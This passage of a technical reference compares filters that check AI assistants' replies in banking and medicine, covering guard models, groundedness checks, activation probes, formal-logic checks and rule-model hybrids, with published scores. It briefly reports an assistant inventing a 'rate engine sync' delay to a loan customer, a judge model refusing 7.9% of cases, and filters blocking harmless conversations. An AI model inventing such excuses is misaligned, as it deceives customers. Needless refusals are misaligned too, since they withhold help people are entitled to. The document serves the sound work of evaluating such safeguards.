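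Dou and colleagues also tested how the model adapts to a new policy. They ran more self-play on 10 documents from outside the training data, without any human labels. F1 on 100 new questions, all of them violations, rose from 0.684 to 0.936, which corresponds to catching 88 violations instead of 52. Because the test included no acceptable questions, it could not measure false positives, and a model that flagged everything would have scored a perfect 1. The method could make policy changes much cheaper, but a bank would need to measure false positives before relying on it.

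### ExpGuard

In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a guard model for finance, medicine and law with the South Korean online bank KakaoBank. They started from technical vocabulary instead of regulations, collecting 2,646 terms from Wikipedia and having GPT-4o write harmful and harmless questions around them. One model then answered the questions, and another refused the harmful ones. Three more models labelled the results, and the researchers kept an item only if at least two chose the same category. For the test set of 2,275 items, authors with banking experience checked the financial labels, but nobody with medical or legal expertise checked the others.

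| F1 on replies | Finance | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 0.967 | 0.862 | 0.924 |
| Aegis Defensive (Nvidia) | 0.918 | 0.780 | 0.881 |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.804 |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 0.824 | 0.628 | 0.831 |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.038 |

Choi and colleagues emphasise their 0.153 lead over WildGuard across the three fields. But their lead over Aegis Defensive, which did better than WildGuard on replies, is only 0.055.

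The specialist training probably doesn't explain the lead either. When the researchers retrained the model without any of the financial, medical and legal examples, F1 on replies fell only from 0.927 to 0.920, while F1 on questions fell from 0.933 to 0.853. Replies were probably less affected because most replies to harmful questions either complied or refused, and telling these apart takes little knowledge of finance. A score of 0.967 on such replies is weak evidence that ExpGuard would catch a polite recommendation to an ordinary customer. The specialist data are also synthetic and in English.

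Medicine was the hardest of the three fields for ExpGuard and for most of the other guard models. A clinic that chooses a guard model by its average score may therefore overestimate how well it will work on medical content.

### Why general guard models miss regulated content

Llama Guard 3 took part in all four tests, and its scores on financial content differ enormously.

| Test | Financial items | F1 of Llama Guard 3 |
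|---|---|---|
| Gehrmann and colleagues | Outputs of financial question-answering systems under attack | 0.19 |
| Dou and colleagues | Replies checked against Chinese financial rules | 0.289 |
| Kang and colleagues | Statements, requests and conversations, many about financial crime | 0.496 |
| Choi and colleagues | Replies to questions built around technical terms, including refusals | 0.876 |

The share of violations in a test affects F1 but explains little of the spread in scores. If half of Bloomberg's outputs had been violations instead of about a tenth, Llama Guard 3's F1 would have risen only to about 0.21, because the model would still have missed 88% of them.

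General guard models, like safety training, mainly target content that would be harmful whoever said it, such as instructions for laundering money. Whether "the share fund would suit you" is a violation depends on whether the speaker is permitted to give investment advice, which a general guard model's training labels don't record.

A guard model's policy may also conflict with the firm's. Llama Guard 3 uses a list of hazards from the industry group MLCommons. Gehrmann and colleagues point out that the group's benchmark accepts specialised advice, including financial advice, if it comes with a disclaimer. A disclaimer may be enough for a general chatbot, but it wouldn't make a personal recommendation lawful for a bank that lacks permission to give one. A guard model could therefore apply its own policy correctly and still pass a reply that the bank's policy forbids.

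Technical language hides other violations. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value a lender assigns to an asset to allow for risk. Choi and colleagues give the example of a request for ways to obscure high haircuts, which would mislead people about risk. A model that hasn't learned this meaning of the word is unlikely to flag the request.

A violation can also be a small part of a long reply. The replies in FinGuard's test average 1,723 tokens, and a single sentence can make a reply unlawful. Gehrmann and colleagues similarly found that no guard model caught the more nuanced and complex cases.

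### Whether larger models will close the gap

Some of these failures come from limited understanding of language, so larger models should do better. In FinGuard's test, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters and no special training had an F1 of 0.337 on replies, while one from the same generation with 397 billion parameters, also without special training, reached 0.641. But FinGuard, with 8 billion parameters, still beat the larger model by a wide margin.

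That comparison put the large models at a disadvantage, because the published definitions of the violations are only a few words long. For example, the entry for misleading marketing is "False promotion or hidden risks." A real policy would include detailed rules and examples. GPT-5.1 is also about a year old, and newer models would probably score higher.

Size has mattered less among guard models. Kang and colleagues found that the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the 8-billion version, 0.485 against 0.423. Granite Guardian 3B also scored higher than Granite Guardian 5B. These models are small by current standards, so the results mainly suggest that training data can outweigh a modest difference in size.

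*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested large models much more fairly, by supplying a full written policy with each of 1,000 conversations and asking the model to list every rule the conversation broke. The policies had three levels of difficulty. The first had about 16 independent rules, the second added exceptions and conditions, and the third used a similar structure but with invented concepts that could not have appeared in any model's training data. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, listed exactly the right rules in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third.

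Those figures understate the model's accuracy on individual rules, because one mistake on any rule makes the whole answer wrong. If a model judged each of 16 rules correctly 96% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right in only about 52% of cases. By this calculation, GPT-5.5 was probably right about 96% of the time on individual rules at the first level and about 94% at the third, where policies averaged 33 rules. Though good, that accuracy is still too low for a check that runs on every reply. A judge that wrongly flagged 4% of the invented bank's acceptable replies would stop 3,980 of them a day.

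Some of the mistakes resemble those of a word list. GPT-5.5 sometimes flagged a prohibited claim that the assistant had only denied or attributed to someone else. A common error was to apply an exception because a phrase resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation ruled the exception out. Extra reasoning helped with the harder policies but hardly helped with independent rules. GPT-5.5 also refused to process 7.9% of the cases, which would leave a bank with no verdict on those replies.

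Smaller models did much better when they received one rule at a time. On a measure that also gives credit for near misses, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b rose from 23.6% to 52.4%, close to GPT-5.5's 55.5% under the same conditions. GPT-5.5 gained only 1.3 points from the change. A firm with a small judge model should therefore consider a separate call for each rule, while one with a leading model loses little accuracy by putting all the rules in a single call, as GOV.UK Chat does.

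Larger models will probably keep getting better at applying a clear policy, but they can't resolve questions the policy leaves open. A large model may also be too slow or expensive to run on 100,000 replies a day. For many firms, the practical choice will be to have a large model label examples, have experts check some of them, and train a smaller model on the result, much as FinGuard's developers did.

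### Ryt Bank

There are few published results from banks that use such filters with real customers. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the system at Ryt Bank, a licensed Malaysian bank whose customers can make payments by chatting with an assistant. The researchers come from the bank, its AI developer and a Malaysian university, so the paper is not an independent assessment.

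The bank's filter is a language model with fewer than 10 billion parameters and an adapter trained on labelled examples. It receives the customer's message and a list of eight categories, and outputs whether the message is safe, any category it violates and what to tell the customer. The categories include violence, fraud, hate, privacy and politics, but not unsuitable investment advice or wrong fees. The filter runs before the rest of the assistant receives the message, so it would not catch a bad answer to a safe question.

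The bank relies on other measures to keep replies accurate. For payments, software validates details such as the amount and the recipient's bank, and the customer has to approve a summary before any money moves. For general questions, the assistant searches the bank's documents and is instructed not to go beyond them. But another instruction allows it to answer general financial questions from "common financial knowledge", so it could still make false statements or give advice.

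Chua and colleagues report that the assistant had more than 50,000 users and handled about 80,000 transactions a month. Production logs showed made-up or incorrect answers in fewer than 1.5% of cases, mostly in replies to general questions. That figure can include only the errors that somebody noticed. At the invented bank, 1.5% would be 1,500 replies a day, three times its assumed number of violations. The researchers also compared five language models on 2,000 test conversations. Compliance experts rated how safely each model behaved, and the researchers converted the results to a scale from 0 to 1. These scores rank the models but don't measure how many bad messages the filter catches.

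Chua and colleagues make other claims without giving figures. They write that the filter produces fewer false positives than keyword rules, but report neither its recall nor its false-positive rate. They also write that the bank can neutralise a newly reported attack within hours by editing the prompt, and later retrain the adapter to make the fix last. Editing first and retraining later makes sense for any firm with a similar design, provided it reruns the tests after each edit.

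## Checking that a reply is true

A guard model can sometimes recognise investment advice from its wording, but wording alone doesn't show whether "The fee is £150", "Take two tablets every four hours" or "You have 90 days to claim a refund" is true. Checking these statements requires the price list, the prescription or the refund policy. General guard models usually have none of these, and their training labels mark harm, not inaccuracy.

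False statements can also sound conscientious. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) describes a test in which an AI assistant played a bank's loan officer. The assistant's instructions mentioned only that rate information was "loading", but it made up a "rate engine sync with the underwriting module", told the customer the sync was delayed, and promised to discuss her options afterwards.

Ryt Bank, whose assistant makes payments by chat, tolerates made-up content in up to 0.5% of high-stakes cases such as transfers. For general questions, it tolerates up to 2% if the errors are "benign", according to Chua and colleagues. At the invented bank, 2% would be 2,000 replies a day, and a wrong fee in any of them would be hard to call benign.

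### An overdraft reply with three claims

Suppose a small shop owner asks the invented bank's assistant what it would cost to set up a £10,000 overdraft on her business account. The terms of her account read: "The arrangement fee is 1.5% of the overdraft limit. We do not refund it if you cancel the overdraft." The assistant replies: "Good question! The arrangement fee for a £10,000 overdraft is £150. We'll refund it if you cancel within 14 days. Applying won't affect your credit score."

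A groundedness check starts by splitting the reply into claims, usually with a language model. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains that a single verdict on the whole reply can miss an isolated error because the correct content around it obscures it. In that paper, the model copies each claim word for word, since a model that paraphrases may silently correct the mistake the check should find. But a claim like "We'll refund it" is unclear alone, so the software should pass on the preceding sentence with it. Sentences that make no factual claim, such as "Good question!", can be dropped. The medical prompt in *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) similarly leaves out expressions of sympathy.

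The software then finds the passage or record that each claim depends on, in this case the terms of the customer's account. Finally, it tests whether the passage supports the claim. It can use an entailment model, a classifier that estimates how likely a passage is to imply a claim, contradict it or do neither. An LLM judge can give the same three verdicts.

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) includes a good prompt for such a judge. The judge may not use outside medical knowledge, so a plausible claim that the source doesn't mention never counts as supported. The judge must also check whether the claim matches the source's level of certainty. If a doctor's summary lists pneumonia as a possibility, the judge marks the claim that the patient has pneumonia as contradicted.

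| Claim | Evidence in the terms | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The arrangement fee for a £10,000 overdraft is £150 | The fee is 1.5% of the limit, and 1.5% of £10,000 is £150 | Supported |
| The bank will refund the fee if she cancels within 14 days | "We do not refund it if you cancel the overdraft." | Contradicted |
| Applying won't affect her credit score | None | Absent from the source |

A check that looked only for contradictions with the terms would pass the reassuring but quite possibly false claim about her credit score. Flagging every claim absent from the terms would catch it, but would also stop accurate explanations such as "An overdraft lets you spend more than you have in your account". The bank could limit this flagging to claims about costs, deadlines, rights or credit records.

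### Checking figures in financial text

The figure £150 appears nowhere in the terms, so software has to repeat the calculation to check it, rather than just compare the quoted charge with the record. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a check that does this for answers about company accounts. A language model sorts each claim into one of six types. For a stated figure, software extracts the value, unit, period and company and compares them with the relevant table cell. For a calculated figure, it chooses from 47 formula templates, looks up the inputs and recomputes the result.

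The unit and period matter as much as the number. A reply is wrong if it gives a 500-microgram dose as 500 milligrams, or a £150 annual fee as a one-off charge. *FinGround* allows calculated figures to differ by 0.5% because company reports round their numbers. A bank should be stricter about its own charges, since that tolerance would allow a 75p error on a £150 fee.

Guo and colleagues tested the check on 1,200 answers containing 4,847 claims. A model with 8 billion parameters caught 90.2% of the false claims with a precision of 92.7%. FActScore, an older method that splits answers into claims but treats them all alike, caught 79.3% with a precision of 74.2%. The new check caught only 71.4% of false figures that were within 5% of the true one, and a customer is unlikely to notice such errors.

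The false-positive rate is less certain. Guo and colleagues report 6.1%, but their precision and recall imply only about 2% if roughly a fifth of the claims were false, as their breakdown by type suggests. Both rates are per claim. If every acceptable reply at the invented bank contained three claims and the errors were independent, the check would wrongly flag 6% of those replies at the lower rate and 17% at the higher one, or between about 5,900 and 17,000 replies a day. Words such as "approximately" caused about half of the false alarms, so the bank could prevent some of them by telling its assistant to state charges exactly.

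The whole process, including finding evidence and rewriting false claims, took up to 3.8 seconds for 95% of questions. Checking the claims alone took up to 2.1 seconds when the model processed them together. The check alone just fits within the 2.3 seconds the invented bank has for checking a chat reply, but not the 0.15 seconds it has for a spoken one. All the test documents were American company filings in English, which are longer and more complicated than most account terms.

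### Signs of invention in a model's activations

Faster methods check the reply without splitting it. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activations can indicate whether a reply departs from its source, even when the words don't. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and outputs a score. It adds almost no delay if the activations come from the model that generates the reply, because that model has already computed them.

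Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, use a distance instead of a trained classifier:

*D* = √((*a* − *d*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a* − *d*))

Here *a* is a list that summarises the activations for the answer, *d* is a list of the same length that summarises the source passage, and Σ describes how their differences normally vary. The formula gives more weight to a difference in a direction where differences usually vary little. The check flags the answer if *D* exceeds a threshold.

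The method had an AUROC of 0.942 with Llama 3 8B on 1,800 medical answers based on PubMedQA, half of them unfaithful to the source. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad reply higher than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A GPT-4o judge scored 0.948 but took about 5.3 seconds, while computing the distance took 0.77 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues made the bad cases by replacing the source passage with one that contradicted it, which is cruder than most real errors. In a harder test, the passage was on the right subject but supported the answer only partly, as with the claim about the shopkeeper's credit score. AUROC for telling these cases from faithful ones was as low as 0.92 on medical questions and 0.82 on general ones.

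Other probes look for invented names, dates and citations. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) caught about 70% of them in long answers, including answers to health questions, at a false-positive rate of 10%. These rates apply to each name or date, so longer replies would trigger more false alarms. The probes were trained on facts from the web and do not specifically target contradictions of a supplied document. They might miss the false refund promise, which contains no invented name or date. Obeso and colleagues consider them too unreliable for production.

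Many banks rent a model whose activations they can't access. For these cases, *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) has a second model process the source, the question and the finished reply, and applies the probe to that model's activations. The paper compares this method with other detectors on 2,700 replies from RAGTruth, a public dataset in which people marked the unsupported passages.

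| Detector | AUROC | F1 | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, an entailment model | 0.663 | 0.577 | 131 ms (older processor) |
| LLM judge with 3 billion parameters | 0.661 | 0.239 | 41 ms |
| LettuceDetect, which marks unsupported words | 0.864 | 0.792 | 81 ms |
| Probe on a 3-billion-parameter model | 0.879 | 0.738 | 60 ms |
| Probe on a 14-billion-parameter model | 0.894 | 0.763 | 198 ms |
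| LettuceDetect and the 14-billion-parameter probe averaged | 0.924 | 0.820 | At least 198 ms |

The judge was a small model with a single untuned prompt, so its poor result is weak evidence against LLM judges in general. The probes' results also depend on the test. About 35% of the replies were bad. The largest probe's F1 fell to about 0.40 on replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, of which only about 10% were bad. At the invented bank, only 0.5% of replies are bad. The probes also did worse on dialogue from another dataset, and Rathmayr and colleagues make no claim about finance or medicine.

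There is stronger evidence against activation-based detectors in general. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) retested 22 methods and found that four of six popular test sets put both the right and the wrong answer into the prompt. A crude comparison of the answers' wording, which used no activations, scored up to 0.98 on those four sets. On RAGTruth, where models wrote the replies freely, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, which is no better than guessing.

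This is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of almost 0.9 on the same dataset. The difference is most likely due to the amount of training data, although neither paper tests this. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a sample of 500 RAGTruth replies, whereas Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090. Part of the higher score also comes from pooling replies by six models with very different error rates. When Rathmayr and colleagues scored each model separately, their best probe averaged 0.857.

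Training on realistic examples seems essential. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), a method based on prepared pairs of right and wrong answers scored 0.943 on such pairs, but the pattern it had learned scored 0.477 on model-generated text. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) found that fine-tuned detectors tend to reproduce the error rate of their training data, whatever the error rate of the text they are checking. A bank that wants to use a probe should therefore train and test it on its own assistant's replies. If the bank also needs a reason for each verdict, it could consider RAGLens, a detector that identifies the activation features behind its score (Xiong, He and colleagues, *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025).

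### Translating claims into logic

A policy with many conditions and exceptions can defeat an entailment model even when it has the right passage. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a check for such policies, called Automated Reasoning checks, which translates the policy and the reply into formal logic. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works. Language models first turn the policy into variables and rules, which staff can correct. The overdraft terms might become:

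- fee = 0.015 × limit
- if cancelled, then not refunded

When a reply arrives, language models translate each claim into a premise *P* and a conclusion *C*. For the refund claim, *P* is "cancelled" and *C* is "refunded". A solver, which is a program that tests whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then combines them with the policy's rules *M*:

- If *M*, *P* and "not *C*" cannot all be true, the conclusion follows and the claim is valid.
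- If *M*, *P* and *C* cannot all be true, the claim is invalid.
- If both combinations are possible, the claim is "satisfiable", meaning that its truth depends on something the reply leaves out.

The solver would find the claim about the £150 fee valid and the refund claim invalid. The rules have no variable for credit scores, so the language models could not translate the third claim.

The "satisfiable" verdict helps find missing conditions. An and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that tells a pensioner that $35.40 is not enough to enter a park in the low season. The solver found that she could get in by first buying $15 of credit for $9, for a total of $35.34 including tax. Two of Anthropic's Claude models had accepted the chatbot's answer.

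The solver's logic is reliable, but the translation of a claim into formulas may contain errors. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) points out that a solver checks only the formulas it receives, so if the translation omits a premise, the result may be valid for a different problem. To reduce this risk, the AWS service has three language models translate each claim and, by default, gives a verdict only if their translations agree.

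In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) propose searching for a formula strict enough to guarantee the original statement. Enforcing it could stop some good replies but would not let a bad one through. The method has machine-checked proofs, but for ordinary language it still relies on a language model to judge whether one statement implies another.

### What Amazon's 99% counts

AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). A buyer could easily take this to mean that the service recognises 99% of correct replies. The announcement doesn't define the figure, but it probably refers to what the developers' paper calls soundness:

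soundness = 1 − (bad answers approved / all decisions)

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 policy documents, three times each, for 1,689 decisions. It approved 10 bad answers, so its soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. Soundness doesn't penalize rejecting good answers, so a check that approved nothing would score 100%. The service approved only 169 of the 1,131 good answers.

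In the paper, "recall" is the share of good answers that the service approves. The figures below instead use this reference's definitions and count every answer that a method did not approve as flagged.

| Method | Recall: bad answers flagged | False-positive rate: good answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AWS service, three translations | 98.2% | 85.1% |
| AWS service, one translation | 95.2% | 72.0% |
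| LLM judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 93.7% | 64.6% |
| The same judge with extended reasoning | 91.2% | 45.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares the answer with newly generated ones | 78.9% | 13.7% |
| MiniCheck | 65.1% | 15.6% |

If all 500 of the invented bank's daily violations were false statements, the AWS service would miss only about 9 of them at these rates, but it would also flag about 85,000 acceptable replies. An and colleagues argue that an unapproved answer is not a failure, because the firm can revise it or pass it to staff. That may be reasonable for a few difficult questions about insurance claims, but the bank couldn't pass most of its conversations to staff.

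The test's design may have affected the result, because the researchers created most of the bad answers mechanically, for example by removing a condition, and used policy rules that nobody had corrected. They also ran a small test on the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. After people spent several hours correcting the rules, the service approved 20 of 44 good answers, up from 11, and none of 18 bad ones, down from two. Much of the work went into resolving ambiguities in the policy, such as whether a passenger could claim a refund after taking a flight that left five hours late.

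The service takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, which is too slow for the invented bank's chat. According to AWS's documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service also supports only US English, needs the complete reply, and reports its findings without blocking anything. The bank could still use it to test pre-approved answers before publishing them, when a 15-second delay doesn't matter and staff can review every answer the service doesn't approve.

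### What groundedness cannot show

A "supported" verdict means that the claim agrees with the source, but Guo and colleagues warn that the source may be wrong. Suppose the invented bank raises its arrangement fee to 1.75% on Monday but doesn't update the assistant's documents until Wednesday. For two days, every reply that quotes 1.5% will pass the check. *FinRAG-12B* (2026), which describes a language model for banking, notes that interest rates and policies change often and that a model should decline to answer if the information it needs is unavailable. The bank could date its documents, as it does its tests, and have the check reject any documents that have expired.

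The search program may also retrieve the wrong passage. If it retrieves the terms of a student account with no arrangement fee, the assistant might tell the shopkeeper that her overdraft is free to set up, and a check against the same passage would not catch the error. The check should instead look up the terms separately, using the account type on the customer's record.

Finally, a reply can be true and still leave out something the customer needs to know. "The arrangement fee is £150" is correct, but the shopkeeper asked what the overdraft would cost, and she will also pay interest. Checking each claim in the reply cannot reveal the omission, so the bank still needs its rules on required wording. A logic-based check can expose a missing condition, but only if its rules contain a variable for it. AWS gives the example of a student who says he can submit homework late because he has a fake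 doctor's note. Its service might find this valid if the rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine.

In a clinic, whether a reply leaves out something important may depend on the patient. "You can take ibuprofen for the pain" may match the clinic's leaflet exactly but be dangerous for someone who takes blood thinners. A check can catch that omission only if it has the patient's list of medicines as well as the leaflet.

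## Rules and models compared on the same replies, and combined

Most of the scores so far come from separate tests, so they don't show how different filters would treat the same reply. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, University of California, Irvine, October 2026) compares two filters on the same chatbot replies to people who might be in a mental-health crisis. One is an LLM judge. The other is a hybrid, in which a language model answers factual questions about the exchange and written rules turn the answers into a verdict. Neither filter was better overall, but they made different mistakes.

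### Four checks from two clinicians

Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled the rules. The research team wrote a first draft from published guidelines. The clinicians then marked example messages, answered questions that the draft had left open, and corrected the text. They ended up with four checks:

- If the person is in crisis or the conversation is about self-harm, the reply must contain 988 or 911, the US numbers for the crisis line and the emergency services.
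- If the person's distress, or its effect on daily life, is moderate or worse, the reply must suggest a licensed professional.
- The reply may name a medicine but must not give a dose or instructions for taking it.
- If the conversation is about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not give a numeric target or approve of the behaviour.

The last check would cover the calorie targets that Tessa, the eating disorders chatbot, gave to Sharon Maxwell.

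The hybrid uses Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to answer fifteen questions, such as whether the message mentions a lethal means and whether the reply names a medicine. A text match answers the sixteenth, which is whether the reply contains 988 or 911. The first check then reduces to a line of logic:

flag if (crisis or self-harm) and not (988 or 911 in the reply)

If the model can't determine a fact, the hybrid assumes the more cautious value, for example that the person is in crisis. Lyu and colleagues used a solver to prove seven properties of the rules. They also ran all 393,216 valid combinations of facts through the rules and confirmed that each leads to exactly one outcome. These checks show that the rules are consistent, but not that the model's fifteen answers are correct.

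The judge used the same model and received the full text of the rules, including the instruction to assume the worst when in doubt. It gave its verdict in a single step, without the result of the text match.

### Where the hybrid and the judge disagreed

Each filter could pass a reply, add a line recommending a professional, or block the reply in one of two ways. The two filters chose the same outcome for 104 of 294 conversations, or 35.4%. They agreed on the medication check in 95.2% of conversations, but on the crisis-number check in only 48.6%.

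| | Hybrid | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Replies flagged for lacking a crisis number that they contained | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
| False crisis alarms, by the clinicians' labels | 39 of 81 (48.1%) | 23 of 81 (28.4%) |
| Missing crisis numbers that the filter overlooked, by the same labels | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Blocked conversations among those chosen as harmless | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Outcomes that varied over three runs with random sampling | 37 of 294 | 30 of 294 |
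| Average time per conversation | 14.0 s | 4.0 s |

The judge's clearest failure was wrongly flagging 55 replies for lacking a crisis number, since the rule requires only that the digits be present. When the hybrid used the same model to check those replies for a recognised resource, it found one in 54 of the 55. The model made the error when it had to apply all the rules at once. Letting the judge write out its reasons hardly helped, as it still wrongly flagged 54 replies for a missing number.

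Reasons did help with the fourth check, reducing the number of replies the judge flagged for numeric targets or approval of harmful behaviour from 106 to 35. Of 20 replies sampled at random from the 106, 19 contained neither.

The hybrid can't make the judge's mistake about crisis numbers, because a text match decides that part. Its false alarms came from the other half of the rule, where the model flagged signs of crisis in too many messages and the cautious default added more. The judge was better at recognising that nothing was wrong, so a clinic that already uses a judge could keep it and let a text match overrule it on crisis numbers.

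When the two filters disagree, the study usually can't show which was right. The clinicians labelled the users' messages, not the replies, so only the crisis-number check can be scored against their labels, and only for 94 conversations. Those conversations contain just 13 violations, so it means little that both filters missed the same number. The clinicians also disagreed on 52 of the 94 items, and the study used the more experienced one's label. All the results depend on one model from 2024 and one main prompt for each filter.

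### How a revision raised blocking

During the work, one clinician decided that self-injury without suicidal intent should also require a crisis number. The team added this to the rules, narrowed the definition of acute distress, and reworded the questions to the model. On the messages the clinicians had labelled, the revised hybrid correctly identified 60.5% of those that didn't call for a crisis number, up from 27.6%, but it identified fewer of those that did (83.3%, down from 94.4%).

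The result was much worse when Lyu and colleagues tested both versions on 500 borderline health prompts that they had kept out of the design work. Ordinary guard models classify most of these prompts as harmless. The share of replies blocked rose from 6.0% (30 replies) to 16.0% (80 replies).

Because the hybrid keeps facts and rules apart, the researchers could mix old and new versions to find what caused the increase. Applying the new rules to the old facts changed one outcome in 500. Applying the old rules to the new facts produced 74 blocks, so most of the increase came from the reworded questions. In 56 conversations, the model no longer gave a definite answer about acute distress, and the cautious default classified all 56 as crises.

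An LLM judge would not have allowed this kind of diagnosis. But the hybrid left only 56 of the 500 replies unchanged and added a referral to 364, nearly always because the model couldn't grade the person's distress or its effect on daily life. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the hybrid is not ready for real users.

### Other hybrids

A second comparison found a similar trade-off. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to estimate the probability that each of 16 facts is true, and a logic program to combine the probabilities. The researchers tested this hybrid on 450 prompts, 200 of them unsafe. After the hybrid checked and repaired the replies, 0.5% of the unsafe prompts still received harmful help, compared with 6.0% for an LLM judge. But the hybrid refused or needlessly limited 14.4% of the safe requests, compared with 5.2% for the judge. Another language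 model scored these results, so they are estimates.

Both hybrids were stricter than the judge, largely by design. The Irvine hybrid treats uncertainty as unsafe. If it had treated undetermined facts as absent, it would have blocked 24 of the 500 borderline replies instead of 80. Chatterji and colleagues give safety rules priority over rules against needless refusal.

Hybrids can also be more consistent than the Irvine results suggest. In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) have a strong model turn a written policy into a program that asks small models narrow questions and combines their answers with ordinary code. Another model then writes examples on which the program might depart from the policy, and the first model corrects any errors in the program. On four tasks, including one that required counting events across a long conversation, the finished programs were about as accurate as leading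 reasoning models and changed their verdicts far less between runs. Mazza and Levi ask each question separately and reword any that a small model can't answer reliably, whereas the Irvine hybrid, whose verdicts varied slightly more than the judge's, asked all its questions in a single call.

Writing rules as code doesn't always beat giving them to a model. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviews disputes over damaged parcels at the Chinese delivery company SF Express. The rules scored 79.6% as Python code and 69.8% as a prompt for Claude Opus 4.6. But staff had spent 22 days improving the code, and approving every appeal would have scored 74.6%. On another set of 139 cases, the code scored 74.1% and a language model scored 82.7%.

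### Simple filters and judges on the same texts

The best filter depends on what it has to find. *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (Broyde and Joshi, 2026), a Google Cloud study, compared several filters on synthetic texts for a clinic's assistant. Pattern matching for names, dates and record numbers caught about 97% of the texts containing patient identifiers, with one false alarm in 832, and took 0.05 milliseconds. A small Gemini model used as a judge classified 99.6% of the same texts correctly but took about a second.

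The gap was much wider for requests for unethical medical help. A classifier based on word counts was right 76.9% of the time and the judge 93.6%. When the researchers removed giveaway words such as "fake" and "bypass" from the requests, the scores fell to 68.4% and 89.5%. *Lattice* (2026) found a similar ranking on 652 conversations, half of them harmful. Keyword matching had an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.66 for Llama Guard and 0.87 for NeMo Guardrails, an Nvidia toolkit for programming such checks.

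A small trained model can match a judge if its training examples closely resemble the texts it will check. Broyde and Joshi trained a classifier with 335 million parameters on four clinic rules, covering patient data, diagnosis, plain language and respect for the clinic. On 1,000 texts, the classifier was right 98.9% of the time in 39 milliseconds, and the judge was right 99.2% of the time in 569 milliseconds. The classifier's training texts were made in the same way as the test texts, an advantage the judge didn't have. The classifier did slightly better than the judge on diagnosis and worse on plain language, so a clinic could choose between them for each rule.

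In *PGuard* (2026), six general guard models wrongly flagged 0.9% to 5.8% of ordinary replies. At the invented bank, that would be about 900 to 5,800 replies a day.

### Whether a verdict depends on the rule

A correct verdict doesn't prove that a model applied the rule it was given. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested five models on cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy. They then deleted the rule, replaced it with one from another area, or changed "must" to "must not". With the correct rule, the four general models were right on 90% to 92% of cases. For Llama 3.3 70B, the model in the Irvine study, deleting the rule changed 6.1% of verdicts and reversing it changed 8.4%.

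Many of these cases could probably be decided correctly without reading the rule. Deciding them that way does no harm unless a firm's rule differs from the standard a model applies by default. Llama Guard 3, the only guard model in the test, was right on 51% of cases and labelled nearly everything compliant. The researchers had to adapt its prompt to accept custom rules, which may have lowered its accuracy.

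This makes it harder for a bank to rely on editing an LLM judge's prompt. If the bank gains permission to give limited-scope advice in June 2027 and edits the prompt accordingly, most of its old test replies will have the same correct verdict before and after the change. The judge could therefore pass the test even if the edit had no effect on its verdicts. To check that the edit worked, the bank needs test replies that were violations in May and are acceptable in June.

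### The four kinds of filter side by side

| | Written rules | Guard models | LLM judges | Hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Broyde and Joshi: 97% of texts with patient identifiers. *Lattice*: F1 of 0.48 on harmful conversations | Dou and colleagues: F1 of 0.854 on financial replies after specialist training, 0.289 for Llama Guard 3 | Broyde and Joshi: 98.6% of violations of four clinic rules | Lyu and colleagues: 11 of 13 missing crisis numbers, the same as the judge |
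| Typical error | Grynets and colleagues: missed a reworded promise of a refund | *PGuard*: false alarms on 0.9% to 5.8% of ordinary replies | Lyu and colleagues: flagged 55 of 65 replies for lacking a number they contained | Lyu and colleagues: blocked 22 of 50 conversations chosen as harmless |
| Latency | Broyde and Joshi: 0.05 ms | *RealGuard*: 29 to 68 ms | Broyde and Joshi: 0.57 s. Lyu and colleagues: 4.0 s | Lyu and colleagues: 14.0 s |
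| Explainability | Mazza and Levi: the same text always gets the same verdict, based only on what the pattern contains | Sadhu and colleagues: deleting the rule changed 1.4% of verdicts | Sadhu and colleagues: deleting the rule changed 5% to 8% of verdicts | Lyu and colleagues: traced all 37 unstable outcomes to named facts |
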